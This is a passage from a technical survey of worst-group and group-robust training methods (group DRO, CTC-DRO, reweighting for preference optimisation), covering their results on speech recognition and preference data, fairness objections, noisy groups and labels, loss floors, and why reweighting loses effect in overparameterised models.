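Part of the cause was the standard loss for these models, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which is the negative log probability of the whole transcript and tends to be larger for longer recordings. In that set, Spanish recordings averaged 11.1 seconds and English ones 5.0. Group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though Spanish was among the best-recognised languages. Languages also differ in their loss floors, which are hard to estimate for speech.

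Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not help, and it shrinks the gradients from long recordings, which carry the most information. On one set, MMS trained with group DRO had a worst-language error of 86.6% without dividing, 91.5% after dividing by recording length and 170.7% after dividing by transcript length.

CTC-DRO makes two changes instead. It draws each batch from a single language, with about 50 seconds of audio in total, and adds up the losses in the batch. It updates the weights only after it has seen every language. It also divides each loss by the group's current weight plus a constant α:

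w_g ← w_g · exp(η · L_g / (w_g + α)), rescaled to sum to one.

The more weight a group already has, the less a given loss adds to it. For fixed losses, the weights stop changing when L_g/(w_g + α) is the same for every group that still has weight, so w_g + α is proportional to the loss in those groups. With α = 0, the weights are proportional to the losses, as in the checkpoint rule with a = 1. A very large α gives the all-or-nothing weights of group DRO. For values of α in between, a group with a low enough loss still gets no weight. With six groups and α = 0.1, any group whose loss is below 37.5% of the average gets none.

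The table shows the error on the worst language, with the average error over the six languages in brackets. The four rows include the largest gain over ordinary training and the one comparison in which CTC-DRO raised the average error.

| Languages and model | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 2 with more data, XLS-R | 97.2% (28.0%) | 102.9% (44.0%) | 51.4% (18.8%) |
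| Set 5, XLS-R | 114.8% (29.9%) | 92.9% (36.8%) | 71.5% (23.8%) |
| Set 1, MMS | 60.8% (23.4%) | 86.6% (30.5%) | 56.8% (22.9%) |
| Set 3, XLS-R | 33.2% (17.0%) | 38.0% (25.1%) | 32.2% (17.7%) |

CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 comparisons. Ordinary training also used the length-matched batches, so the difference between the two methods comes from the weights. But the small gains are not reliable. Over four random seeds, the gain for XLS-R on set 1 averaged 17.9 points, but on set 3 CTC-DRO was 1.5 points worse than ordinary training.

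Removing either the length-matched batches or the smoothed weights made the worst-language error much higher. On set 5, which contains the six languages listed above, MMS with full CTC-DRO had a worst-language error of 57.5%. This rose to 84.6% without length-matched batches and to 102.1% without smoothed weights. Removing the smoothing also raised the average error from 24.3% to 97.9%, so the model had learned almost nothing in any language. The loss scale may explain part of this. CTC-DRO sums the losses in a batch, while group DRO averages them, so the same weight step has a larger effect once the smoothing is gone.

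Weights can collapse onto one group even when the groups' losses are comparable. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a speech model to predict four different codings of the same recordings, treating each coding as a group. At one point in training, the four losses were between 3.29 and 3.35, yet the weights were 0, 0, 0 and 1. The update adds a multiple of the loss to each weight, so small differences build up if they persist. After further training on transcribed speech, this model got 9.1% of words wrong on average, compared with 8.9% for equal weights. A penalty that kept the weights between about 0.23 and 0.28 at the reported point reduced the error rate to as little as 8.4%.

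### The losses of the other groups

Average error rates don't show that some languages lose much more than others. On set 5, group DRO cut MMS's error on Japanese from 90.0% to 62.2%, but its error on German rose from 5.4% to 27.6% and on English from 11.1% to 27.0%. CTC-DRO cut the error on Japanese further, to 57.5%, with less harm to the other languages overall, though the error on German still doubled to 10.9% and the error on Hebrew rose from 30.2% to 39.2%.

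Bartelds and colleagues checked whether recognition gets worse for the best-recognised language in each set. With an hour of data per language, that language's error averaged 3.0% under ordinary training, 3.7% under CTC-DRO and 6.6% under group DRO. Only the increase under group DRO was statistically significant.

The languages in the middle can lose more. In a run with 18 languages and all the available data, CTC-DRO reduced XLS-R's worst-language error from 95.5% to 72.9% and its average error from 28.2% to 25.4%, but 13 languages got worse. Swati's error rose from 7.5% to 26.4% and Guarani's from 9.4% to 21.1%, while the error for Burmese, previously the worst language, fell from 95.5% to 44.1%.

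Much of what the other languages lose may be avoidable, because languages, like tasks, compete mainly for model capacity. A better method or a larger model could serve them all, but neither helps when two groups of people want opposite answers to the same prompt.

The two-group example with c = 6 is such a case. The middle row weights each group in proportion to its loss, which leads to the same solution as minimising the sum of the squared losses.

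| Weights | Weight on B | t | Loss of A | Loss of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Proportional to loss | 74% | −0.48 | 2.19 | 6.27 | 4.23 |
| All on B | 100% | −1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The worst-group objective requires the last row, because B has the larger loss throughout. Full correction lowers B's loss from 7 to 6 and raises A's from 1 to 4. The first part of the correction raises A's loss much less per unit of improvement for B than the rest does. Going from equal to proportional weights produces 73% of the total reduction in B's loss and 40% of the total increase in A's. Moving from t = −0.9 to t = −1 lowers B's loss by only 0.01 and raises A's by 0.39. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly, the share of faith-based answers falls from 50% to 27% over the whole correction.

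### The objection and the egalitarian reply

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, call it a "recurrent reproach" that the worst-group objective may put too much emphasis on a single group, especially when there are many groups. In the example, the solution would be the same with a hundred groups like A, which would together lose 300 so that B could gain 1. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) similarly notes that if one person's welfare is zero, the minimum is zero regardless of everyone else's.

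A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi gives the objection a formal basis. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on aligning language models with varied preferences, restates it. Suppose each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, and society does too and treats people symmetrically. If society is also indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then it must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

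Someone who defends the worst-group objective has to reject the premise that society follows expected utility, as the message about loss shows. As before, each group values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that always gives the same answer, whether faith-based or secular, has a minimum of 0. A policy that picks between them by coin flip gives both groups an expected value of 0.5, so the worst-group objective prefers it. A society that follows expected utility can't have this preference, because if it is indifferent between two outcomes, it must also be indifferent between either one and a lottery over them. An egalitarian can answer that giving both groups a chance is fairer than always siding with one, and that the premise leaves this out.

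The more basic egalitarian reply is that a gain to one person does not compensate another. *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that critics often accuse utilitarianism of ignoring the distinctness of individuals. It contrasts utilitarianism with John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. By that standard, the last row of the table is defensible because even after A gives up 3, its loss is 4, which is still lower than B's loss of 6.

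This reply works only if the losses measure how well off people are. In the example, all of B's remaining loss comes from pairs on which B's own labels disagree, which may not make B's members worse off than A's. The principle also concerns people's overall position in society, and a group that scores worst on a preference dataset may not be disadvantaged in any other way. Max-min is easier to justify when the groups are tasks or qualities of one model. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes the aim in that setting as a model with no obvious drawback on any objective, and treats max-min as the extreme case in a family of methods for combining objectives.

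The objective can leave one group with a higher loss than necessary without helping another. Tanji and colleagues point out that it avoids a known fault of methods that require equal error rates, which can reach equality by making every group worse. They also state that, with convex losses, no other model can improve on a worst-group solution for one group without harming another, but this claim needs a further condition. Suppose B has no view on the disputed pair, so its loss is 6 whatever t is. Every t for which A's loss is at most 6 is then a worst-group solution. Once all the weight is on B, training stops moving t, and A's loss can stay at 1 even though reducing it to 0 would not raise B's loss.

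*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025), which calls strict max-min "extremist", mentions a rule called leximin that would fix this case. Among the policies that are equally good for the worst-off group, leximin picks the one that is best for the second-worst-off group, and so on. It would set t = 1 when B has no view. When B prefers the secular answer, leximin gives the same result as strict max-min, because even a gain of 0.01 for the worst-off group takes priority over any loss to A that leaves A better off than B.

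## Noise: mistaking a noisy group for a badly served one

The worst-group objective depends on identifying which group is worst off, and three kinds of noise can cause the wrong group to be chosen. Score noise comes from evaluating a group on too few examples, gradient noise comes from training on too few, and label noise comes from annotators who contradict one another or themselves. More evaluation data reduces score noise but not label noise, because a group with contradictory labels has a high loss even when it is measured accurately.

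### The lowest of several scores

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on each of five groups, and a developer scores it on 60 preference pairs per group. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or 5.9 percentage points. The lowest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard errors below the true value, so the expected lowest score is about 63%. The expected highest is about 77%, a gap of 14 points between groups that the model serves equally well.

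The developer would need about 2,800 pairs per group to bring the expected lowest score within one point of the true score. Dividing the data into finer groups increases the error. If the developer splits the same 300 pairs among 20 groups of 15, the expected lowest score falls to about 47%.

Noise can also hide a real difference. If one group's true accuracy is 65% and the other four are at 70%, the weaker group gets the lowest score in only about 44% of evaluations with 60 pairs per group.

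Ramesh and colleagues tested group-robust preference optimization on 10% of each country's survey data, which leaves about 31 items for China and 71 for Japan. If the true accuracy were 70% for all five countries, the expected lowest score would be about 62%. Because of sample size alone, China would come last about 25% of the time and Japan about 16%. The results are averages over five training runs, but averaging doesn't remove this noise if the runs share the same test items. Comparing two training methods on the same items cancels part of it, so the finding that the robust method helped the worst group is more reliable than any claim about which country is worst off.

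*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studied six common measures of inequality between groups, including the gap between the best and worst scores. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences. For the variance between groups, the expected excess equals the average squared standard error, so a developer can subtract an estimate of it.

Bootstrapping, a common way to get an uncertainty interval by resampling the data, adds the same noise a second time. In simulations with 100 equally served groups, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even when Lum and colleagues had subtracted the noise once. When they corrected for both sources of noise, over 99% of the intervals contained zero. Before this correction, a classifier trained on census data also seemed to correctly identify a larger share of high earners in some racial and age groups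 than in others, but the interval for the variance between groups included zero afterward.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they look for patients whom a drug fails to help. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation in subgroups* (2026) simulates a trial in which the drug has no effect in one subgroup. The standard estimate for that subgroup was unbiased when the analyst named it in advance. When the analyst instead picked whichever subgroup looked worst, the estimate was too pessimistic by 0.29 on a log scale, or about a third. The subgroup with no effect looked worst in only 51% of runs.

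Shrinkage, which pulls each subgroup's estimate towards the overall average, reduced the error to 0.11 in one version and raised the share of correct picks to 63%. It also made the drug look slightly better than it was in the subgroup where it failed. In preference training, the same bias would give a badly served group too little extra weight.

### From noisy losses to noisy weights

How much score noise matters depends on how sharply the weights respond to it. Michel, Ruder and Yogatama (2021), in *Balancing Average and Worst-Case Accuracy in Multitask Learning*, found an extreme case while developing a method called Lookahead-DRO. Instead of giving weight to the task with the highest current loss, the method predicts what training will do. If ℓ_i is the loss on task i, one small gradient step of size λ on task j changes it to about

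ℓ_i − λ · ∇ℓ_i · ∇ℓ_j.

Lookahead-DRO chooses the weights that minimize the largest predicted loss. If several sets of weights do this equally well, it picks the most even one. This prevents one form of weight collapse, because the weights return to equal when the worst task can no longer improve and the others don't conflict.

In preliminary experiments, however, even a little noise in the predicted losses produced very different solutions and large swings in the weights. A case with two tasks shows why. If their gradients are perpendicular and have length 1, and the first task's loss is higher by Δ, the method gives the first task a weight of

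1/2 + Δ/(2λ),

up to a maximum of 1. With λ = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured gap is enough to move a task from half the weight to all of it or none.

Michel and colleagues therefore switched to running weights, which they adjust slightly at each step with a multiplicative update. This made training more stable, but it only partly solved the problem in a synthetic test with noise added to the losses and gradients. On a large multilingual language-modelling dataset, the method still improved the worst-performing languages while barely lowering average performance.

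Ordinary multiplicative weights also pick up noise, because random errors add up along with real differences. Algorithm 1 of Ramesh and colleagues updates a weight only when it draws that group, so the luck of the draw changes the weights even when all the losses are equal. With the settings of the survey experiment and every loss at its starting value of 2,500, the logarithm of the ratio of China's weight to Japan's has a standard deviation of

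5 × 10⁻⁷ × 2,500 × √((2,539/309 + 2,539/712) × T)

after T draws. At T = 10,000 this is 0.43, so the ratio typically drifts by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A real difference of 2% between the two losses would change it by a factor of only 1.3 in the same time. The real difference wins in a longer run, because its effect grows with T and the noise only with √T. Going through the data in shuffled passes, so that every pair comes up equally often, would remove most of this drift.

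### Few examples behind a large weight

When a small group has a large weight, a few examples determine most of the training. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight on example i. It equals the number of examples when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single example has nearly all the weight. *FOSSIL* (2025), a paper on training with small and unbalanced datasets, traces the idea to survey sampling, where unequal weights inflate the error of an estimate in the same way.

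The table shows the effective sample size of the survey data as the weight on China's 309 pairs rises. The other four countries share the remaining weight in proportion to their data.

| Weight on China | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 12% (its share of the data) | 2,539 |
| 20% | 2,401 |
| 50% | 1,086 |
| 90% | 381 |
| 100% | 309 |

A moderate correction adds little sampling error to the gradient. But if individual pairs are equally noisy, a weight of 90% makes the sampling error about 2.6 times as large as it is with equal weights on all pairs.

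The loss can be far greater when a group is tiny. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) reports an experiment with a linear classifier trained on three groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples. Each group had a slightly different correct rule, and the middle group's rule was the best compromise. Group DRO reached the compromise by splitting the weight equally between the two outer groups, so half the weight fell on two examples and the effective sample size was 8 out of 1,000. The paper's own method, described below, trained mostly on the middle group and had a worst-group test loss of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for group DRO.

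The same arithmetic applies to each training batch. If a program draws 32 survey pairs at random and gives China 90% of the weight, the batch is about as noisy as one with five equally weighted pairs. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning for language models, where the weights are uneven because an older version of the policy wrote some of the answers. When a few answers dominate a batch, the updates become erratic. Systems often cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

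Drawing China's pairs more often would make the batches less erratic, but the model would see the same 309 pairs repeatedly and could memorise them.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, observed this kind of damage in image and text classifiers. They balanced the classes, such as blond and non-blond hair, by either drawing the smaller class more often or giving its loss more weight. On the two most unbalanced datasets, worst-group accuracy rose and then collapsed, ending no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the smallest group within the smaller class, such as blond men. Their training runs were longer than usual, about three times as long on the hair-colour data, and well-chosen early stopping appeared to reduce the damage.

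Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse, but it worsened results for the worst group on the waterbird data because it removed many of the rare photographs of landbirds on water. Discarding some examples and then drawing the smaller class more often did better than all three simpler methods on two of the three datasets. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that larger models had a higher worst-group error than smaller ones with reweighting, but a lower one when the researchers cut all groups to the size of the smallest.

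Weights that follow the training loss offer some protection, because once the model memorises a group's examples, the group's loss is low and it stops gaining weight. But the group then looks well served even if the model does badly on new examples from it. Sagawa and colleagues' optional adjustment addresses this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. This compensates for small groups' training loss being too low compared with their loss on new examples, but it also gives those groups more weight, which can reduce the effective sample size further.

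Ramesh and colleagues report overfitting in preference training too. In synthetic experiments with 300 preference pairs, their group-robust version of IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO in some settings, yet it chose answers with worse true rewards. Memorisation can't fully explain the worse rewards, since the loss on held-out pairs improved. They may arise partly because a lower IPO loss does not always lead to better answers. The group-robust version of DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error in the same settings.

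### Groups with contradictory labels

Label noise can attract weight even when every group has plenty of data. If annotators make an error on a share ε of their labels for a pair, the lowest possible IPO loss on it, with a target margin of 1, is

4ε(1 − ε).

The part of the loss caused by label noise is 0 for consistent labels, 0.64 at an error rate of 20% and 1 for random labels. No group weight can remove it, but multiplicative weights respond to it as to any other loss.

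In the two-group example with c = 2, B's coin-flip labels raise A's loss at the worst-group solution from 1 to 2.25, even if they are careless clicks that carry no information about whether a grieving user wants a religious or a secular answer. Subtracting each group's loss floor would prevent this, provided that the developer could estimate those floors.

Piratla and colleagues tested in 2021 whether group DRO mistakes a noisy group for a badly served one. They created three groups that all followed the same simple rule, two with 450 examples and one with 100, and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. The linear classifier couldn't memorise the flipped labels, so the noisy group's loss stayed above the others'. Group DRO trained only on that group and ignored the other 550 examples, including those in the small group it was supposed to protect.

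Their alternative, Common Gradient Descent, asks which group's gradient would most reduce the average loss over all groups. In its basic form, the weight update is

w_g ← w_g · exp(η · ∇L_g · Σ_j ∇L_j), rescaled to sum to one.

A group gains weight if training on it also helps the other groups, and it can lose weight if its gradient opposes theirs. This may explain why the method resists label noise. A cautious classifier that is right about 80% of the time best fits the noisy group's labels, while a confident one best fits the clean groups' labels. Once the classifier becomes more confident than the noisy labels justify, the noisy group's gradient opposes those of the other two groups.

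| Results | Group DRO | Common Gradient Descent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group test loss | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the learned parameters over six runs | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| Worst-group accuracy in a similar test on handwritten digits | 85.9% | 88.8% |

Common Gradient Descent does not solve the worst-group problem, though. Piratla and colleagues prove only that its basic form reaches a stationary point of the average loss. In the two-group example, the basic form would stay at equal weights and t = 0, leaving B's loss at 3. The version they used in practice replaces the gradient product with √(L_g · L_j) times the cosine of the angle between the gradients. With only two groups, the cross term is the same for each, so rescaling the weights cancels it and the update becomes ordinary multiplicative weights. The practical version can therefore protect against a noisy group only when there are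 at least three groups.

On real data, the advantage over ordinary training was less clear. Group DRO scored below ordinary training on four of five tests from WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural differences between groups, but most of these gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. On the fifth, which involved toxic comments, both reweighting methods beat ordinary training by at least 13 points.

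A later test confirms that group DRO is sensitive to wrong labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels at the same rate in every group. Their method, POTER, weights each example by how closely it resembles a small validation set with correct labels, without using the loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

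| Labels flipped | Birds, group DRO | Birds, POTER | Hair colour, group DRO | Hair colour, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 72.9% | 89.4% | 66.9% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 87.9% | 59.5% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 85.3% | 54.8% | 78.2% |

Guessing between two possible answers would be right half the time, so 30% noise removed nearly all of group DRO's benefit. The noise was the same in every group, so worse labels in one group can't be the cause. One possible cause is that the class label helps define the groups. If the program assigned groups after the labels were flipped, many photographs of landbirds on land would have joined the smallest group, which had 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

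Jo and colleagues also put all the noise in the minority groups. POTER still reached 78.3% on the bird data at a flip rate of 60%. A method that corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours fell to 7.5%, far below chance, presumably because most of the neighbours were mislabelled too. Like POTER, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) relies on a clean set with group labels, and it gave mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Both methods need labels that the developer can trust, which are harder to obtain when the labels are opinions.

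*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence that giving extra weight to individual high-loss examples can work despite label noise. With 10% or 20% of the labels flipped, its method still did better than a version that chose the examples at random. The proposed explanation is that mislabelled examples have erratic losses, while examples from under-represented groups have steadily high ones. This difference disappears with group weights, because averaging over hundreds of examples smooths out the fluctuations and leaves a noisy group's loss steadily high too.

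The single-neuron guarantee of Cao and colleagues has the same problem. It measures each group's loss against the labels as given, so a group with many label errors still counts as badly served.

Preference labels are probably noisy enough for this to matter. *PORT* (2026), a paper on making preference training less sensitive to bad labels, cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the annotations in commonly used datasets are wrong. If 20% of one group's labels and 40% of another's were wrong, the groups' lowest possible losses would be 0.64 and 0.96. At β = 0.01, IPO multiplies both by 2,500, making the gap between them 800. With the weight step from the survey experiment, the noisier group's weight relative to the other's would then double about every 1,700 steps, even after the policy had learned everything it could.

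Standard corrections for noisy preference labels don't address differences between groups. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) notes that two earlier methods assume a single error rate. Its own model has two rates, depending on which answer is truly better, but applies both to the whole dataset.

### Error or real disagreement

Whether contradictory labels count as noise depends on why people disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists causes including poor data, ambiguous language, differences in background and inconsistent behaviour by individual annotators. It also warns that patterns in a demographic group may not hold for each member.

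How much raters disagree doesn't show why they disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares a dataset of toxicity ratings with one of safety ratings. Agreement was similarly low in both, at 0.27 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 means full agreement, but demographic traits predicted the toxicity ratings strongly and the safety ratings weakly. Weighting by demographic group would therefore capture part of the disagreement about toxicity and little of the disagreement about safety, although the disagreement it misses isn't necessarily error.

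In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use a statistical model to try to separate careless answers from real disagreement between groups. The model assumes that each group has one correct label for each item and that every annotator either gives that label or answers carelessly. It estimates both the groups' labels and each annotator's reliability. In simulations with known answers, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone, partly because that model treats people who consistently disagree with the majority as careless. A developer who cleans preference data by removing annotators who often disagree with the majority could therefore remove the minority's preferences.

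Recovering a small group's view takes many more labels per item. When a group made up 30% of the simulated annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach the same accuracy. If annotators were assigned at random, about 59% of items with five labels and about a fifth of items with 15 would have no label from a group that small. Ivey and colleagues recommend collecting enough labels from each group instead of just collecting more overall.

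On real ratings, classifiers trained on the cleaned labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues take this as a sign that offensiveness ratings do not vary systematically between groups. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports a notable effect of age and occupation in offensiveness data from the same source. Ivey and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings to two categories, which may have hidden the age effect, and they did not test occupation.

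Their assumption that each group has one correct label is also a strong one for preferences. If 30% of group A would rather have the secular answer to the message about loss, the model counts their choices as careless mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues simplify the survey data in a similar way, taking each country's most popular answer as the preferred one and a random other answer as the rejected one. An answer with 51% support then produces the same label as one with 95% support, so their experiment can't show how the weights respond to a divided country.

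Asking the same people again would help separate error from real disagreement. Annotators who change their answers at random add noise, while those who repeat them have stable preferences that the group label doesn't capture. If the problem is noise, the developer can collect several labels per pair and use the majority. If the disagreement is real, splitting the group would represent its members better but leave less data for each part. Half of China's test set would be about 15 items, with a standard error of 12 points at an accuracy of 70%.

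## Groups that stay worst-off whatever the weighting

Even with clean labels and precise scores, a group can stay in last place however much weight it gets. Sometimes no available policy would move it out of last place. In other cases a better policy exists, but changing the weights does not lead training to it. Adding weight does not help in either case, and in the first it can also harm the other groups.

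### Loss floors

In the two-group example, B's loss exceeds A's by

L_B − L_A = (t + 1)² + c − (t − 1)² = 4t + c.

Training under any weights ends at t = w_A − w_B, which lies between −1 and 1. B's loss minus A's is smallest at t = −1, with all the weight on B, where it equals c − 4. B therefore scores worst under every weighting if c exceeds 4. With c = 3, putting enough weight on B brings t to −0.75, where both losses are 3.06.

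A policy outside this range could still make the losses equal. With c = 6, both are 6.25 at t = −1.5. B would no longer be the only worst-off group, but its loss would be higher than the 6 it has at t = −1.

The threshold is 4 because the groups dispute only one pair. With d disputed pairs, the gap is 4dt + c and the threshold is 4d. The more the groups disagree, the larger the loss floor that weighting can offset, but weighting does this largely by raising A's loss. If c = 0, neither group has a floor above zero, and the conflict alone keeps the worst loss at 1 or more. Any change from t = 0 then helps one group and makes the other the worst-off.

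A similar test works for any number of groups. Suppose the best policy for group g alone gives it a loss of F, and no other group has a higher loss under that policy. No policy can bring g's loss below F, so F is also the lowest possible worst-group loss. Under other weights, g stops being the worst-off group only if another group's loss rises above F.

A group's lowest possible loss depends on both the loss function and the data. If a share p of the labels on a pair favours one answer, the lowest possible DPO loss for that pair is −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p). This is 0.69 for an even split, 0.50 when 80% agree and 0.20 when 95% agree. A policy identical to the reference also has a DPO loss of 0.69, so a group that splits evenly on every pair cannot improve on its starting loss.

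The group with the higher floor under DPO can have the lower floor under IPO. Suppose annotators in one group split 80 to 20 on every pair, while those in another split evenly on 70% of pairs and agree completely on the rest. The DPO floors are 0.50 for the first group and 0.49 for the second, so the first group is worse off. With a target margin of 1, the IPO floors are 0.64 and 0.70, so the second group is worse off.

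Some floors come from limits in the model's abilities. If a small model can't solve a kind of puzzle, a larger one may be able to. But a larger model doesn't help when the floor comes from contradictory labels.

### Groups that are last by definition

Some methods define groups by their scores, so one group is always near the bottom. Panaganti and colleagues sort mathematics problems into bins by their difficulty for the current model, then raise the weight on bins with a high recent loss. They use the average loss per problem so that a bin doesn't gain weight just because it contains many problems. But the bin for the hardest problems will normally have the highest loss however well training goes, because problems move out of it as the model gets better at them.

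The hardest bin's average can fall even while the model improves. Suppose this bin holds every problem with a success rate below 25%, and contains five problems at 5% and five at 20%, for an average of 12.5%. If training raises the second five to 30% and leaves the first five unchanged, the improved problems move to the next bin and the hardest bin's average falls to 5%.

Weighting such bins may still be useful for focusing training on problems that are currently hard for the model. To see whether the model is improving on those problems, a developer has to list them at the start and track the same list throughout.

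### When the model can fit every group

Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit all the examples almost perfectly. Once every group's training loss is near zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both near their minimum. The model may still do much worse on new examples from one group than on those from the others, but the group weights may no longer affect which of the many well-fitting models training finds.

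A small IPO example shows why. The policy has three parameters, all starting at zero, and its margin on a pair is the sum of each parameter times the pair's corresponding feature. Group A has one pair, with features (1, 0, 1), and group B has one pair, with features (0, 1, 1). The target margin is 1 for both pairs.

Each gradient step adds a multiple of each of these two feature lists to the parameters, so the parameters always have the form (a, b, a + b). Fitting both pairs requires 2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1, so a and b are both 1/3. Any positive weights therefore lead to the same parameters, (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Other parameters, such as (1, 1, 0), also fit both pairs, but gradient descent can't reach them from zero.

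The weights do affect the path the parameters take during training. If A has almost all the weight and training stops once A's pair fits, the parameters are about (1/2, 0, 1/2) and B's margin is only 1/2.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study methods that repeatedly reweight training examples, including group DRO. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss.) They prove that the final parameters of a linear model with squared loss don't depend on the weights if the examples' features are linearly independent and the training loss reaches zero. The loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and every weight settles at a positive value.

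Group DRO can meet the condition on the weights, because its updates stop changing them once the losses reach zero. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

They extend the result to very wide neural networks, where predictions on any new input approach those of ordinary training as the width grows. Penalising movement away from the starting parameters allows the weighting to affect the predictions, but only if the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit. If the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. In the digit experiment, the three methods still agreed with a penalty of 0.1 but gave different results with a penalty of 10.

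The argument for logistic loss is different, because the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. At large margins, the loss on an example is about exp(−margin), so multiplying it by a weight w is equivalent to lowering the margin by log w. A weight of 256 lowers the margin by only about 5.5, which matters less as the margins grow. The direction of a linear model's parameters approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, whatever the weights, as long as no weight falls towards zero.

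### Evidence from trained networks

The experiments that prompted this theory are in Byrd and Lipton (2018), *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but for most ratios the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. At the end, on average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine starting points for each weighting.

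The effect of weighting also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. In their image experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They object that the influence of a class then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, and ask how a developer should choose that strength.

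Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem with group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy for group DRO and ordinary training, with accuracy on the training data in brackets.

| Task | Training | Ordinary | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | Until the model fits the data | 41.1% (99.9%) | 41.1% (100.0%) |
| Hair colour | Strong L2 penalty | 37.8% (40.4%) | 86.7% (93.4%) |
| Hair colour | Stopped early | 25.0% (14.2%) | 88.3% (85.1%) |
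| Sentence pairs | Until the model fits the data | 65.7% (99.9%) | 66.4% (99.0%) |
| Sentence pairs | Stopped early | 66.0% (78.6%) | 77.7% (83.3%) |
| Birds | Until the model fits the data | 60.0% (100.0%) | 76.9% (100.0%) |

On the first two tasks, group DRO helped only when the model did not fit the training data perfectly, because the model then had to make errors somewhere and the weights influenced where. On the bird task, however, group DRO did better by 17 points even though both models fitted every training example. The theory describes the result of very long training, and a real run can stop well before that. For the sentence task, which used BERT, a stronger L2 penalty gave similar or worse results, so of the two remedies, only early stopping worked on a language model.

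*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained Byrd and Lipton's results mathematically, and its theory also covers weights that are adjusted during training. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that the problem depends partly on the loss. It studies losses that fall as a power of the margin, such as 1/margin. Multiplying 1/margin by 4 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 4, so the weight's influence doesn't fade as the margins grow.

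*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses the early period of training in which weights have an effect, but its analysis covers only squared loss. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies retraining only the last layer, when that layer has too few parameters to fit every example. Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general solution, citing comparisons on real applications in which it did not give reweighting a significant advantage.

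### Whether this applies to DPO and IPO

The results for squared loss apply to IPO with a log-linear policy, and those for logistic loss apply to DPO. The exact IPO solution in Ramesh and colleagues makes the first case easy to check. For given weights, the best parameters are

θ = (1/(2β)) · (SᵀWS)⁻¹ · SᵀW · **1**,

where each row of S contains the features of one preference pair, W is a diagonal matrix of weights and **1** is a column of ones. If there are as many parameters as pairs and S is invertible, W cancels and θ = (1/(2β)) · S⁻¹ · **1**. With more parameters than pairs, the formula no longer gives a single answer, and gradient descent ends at a solution that is independent of the weights, as in the three-parameter example.

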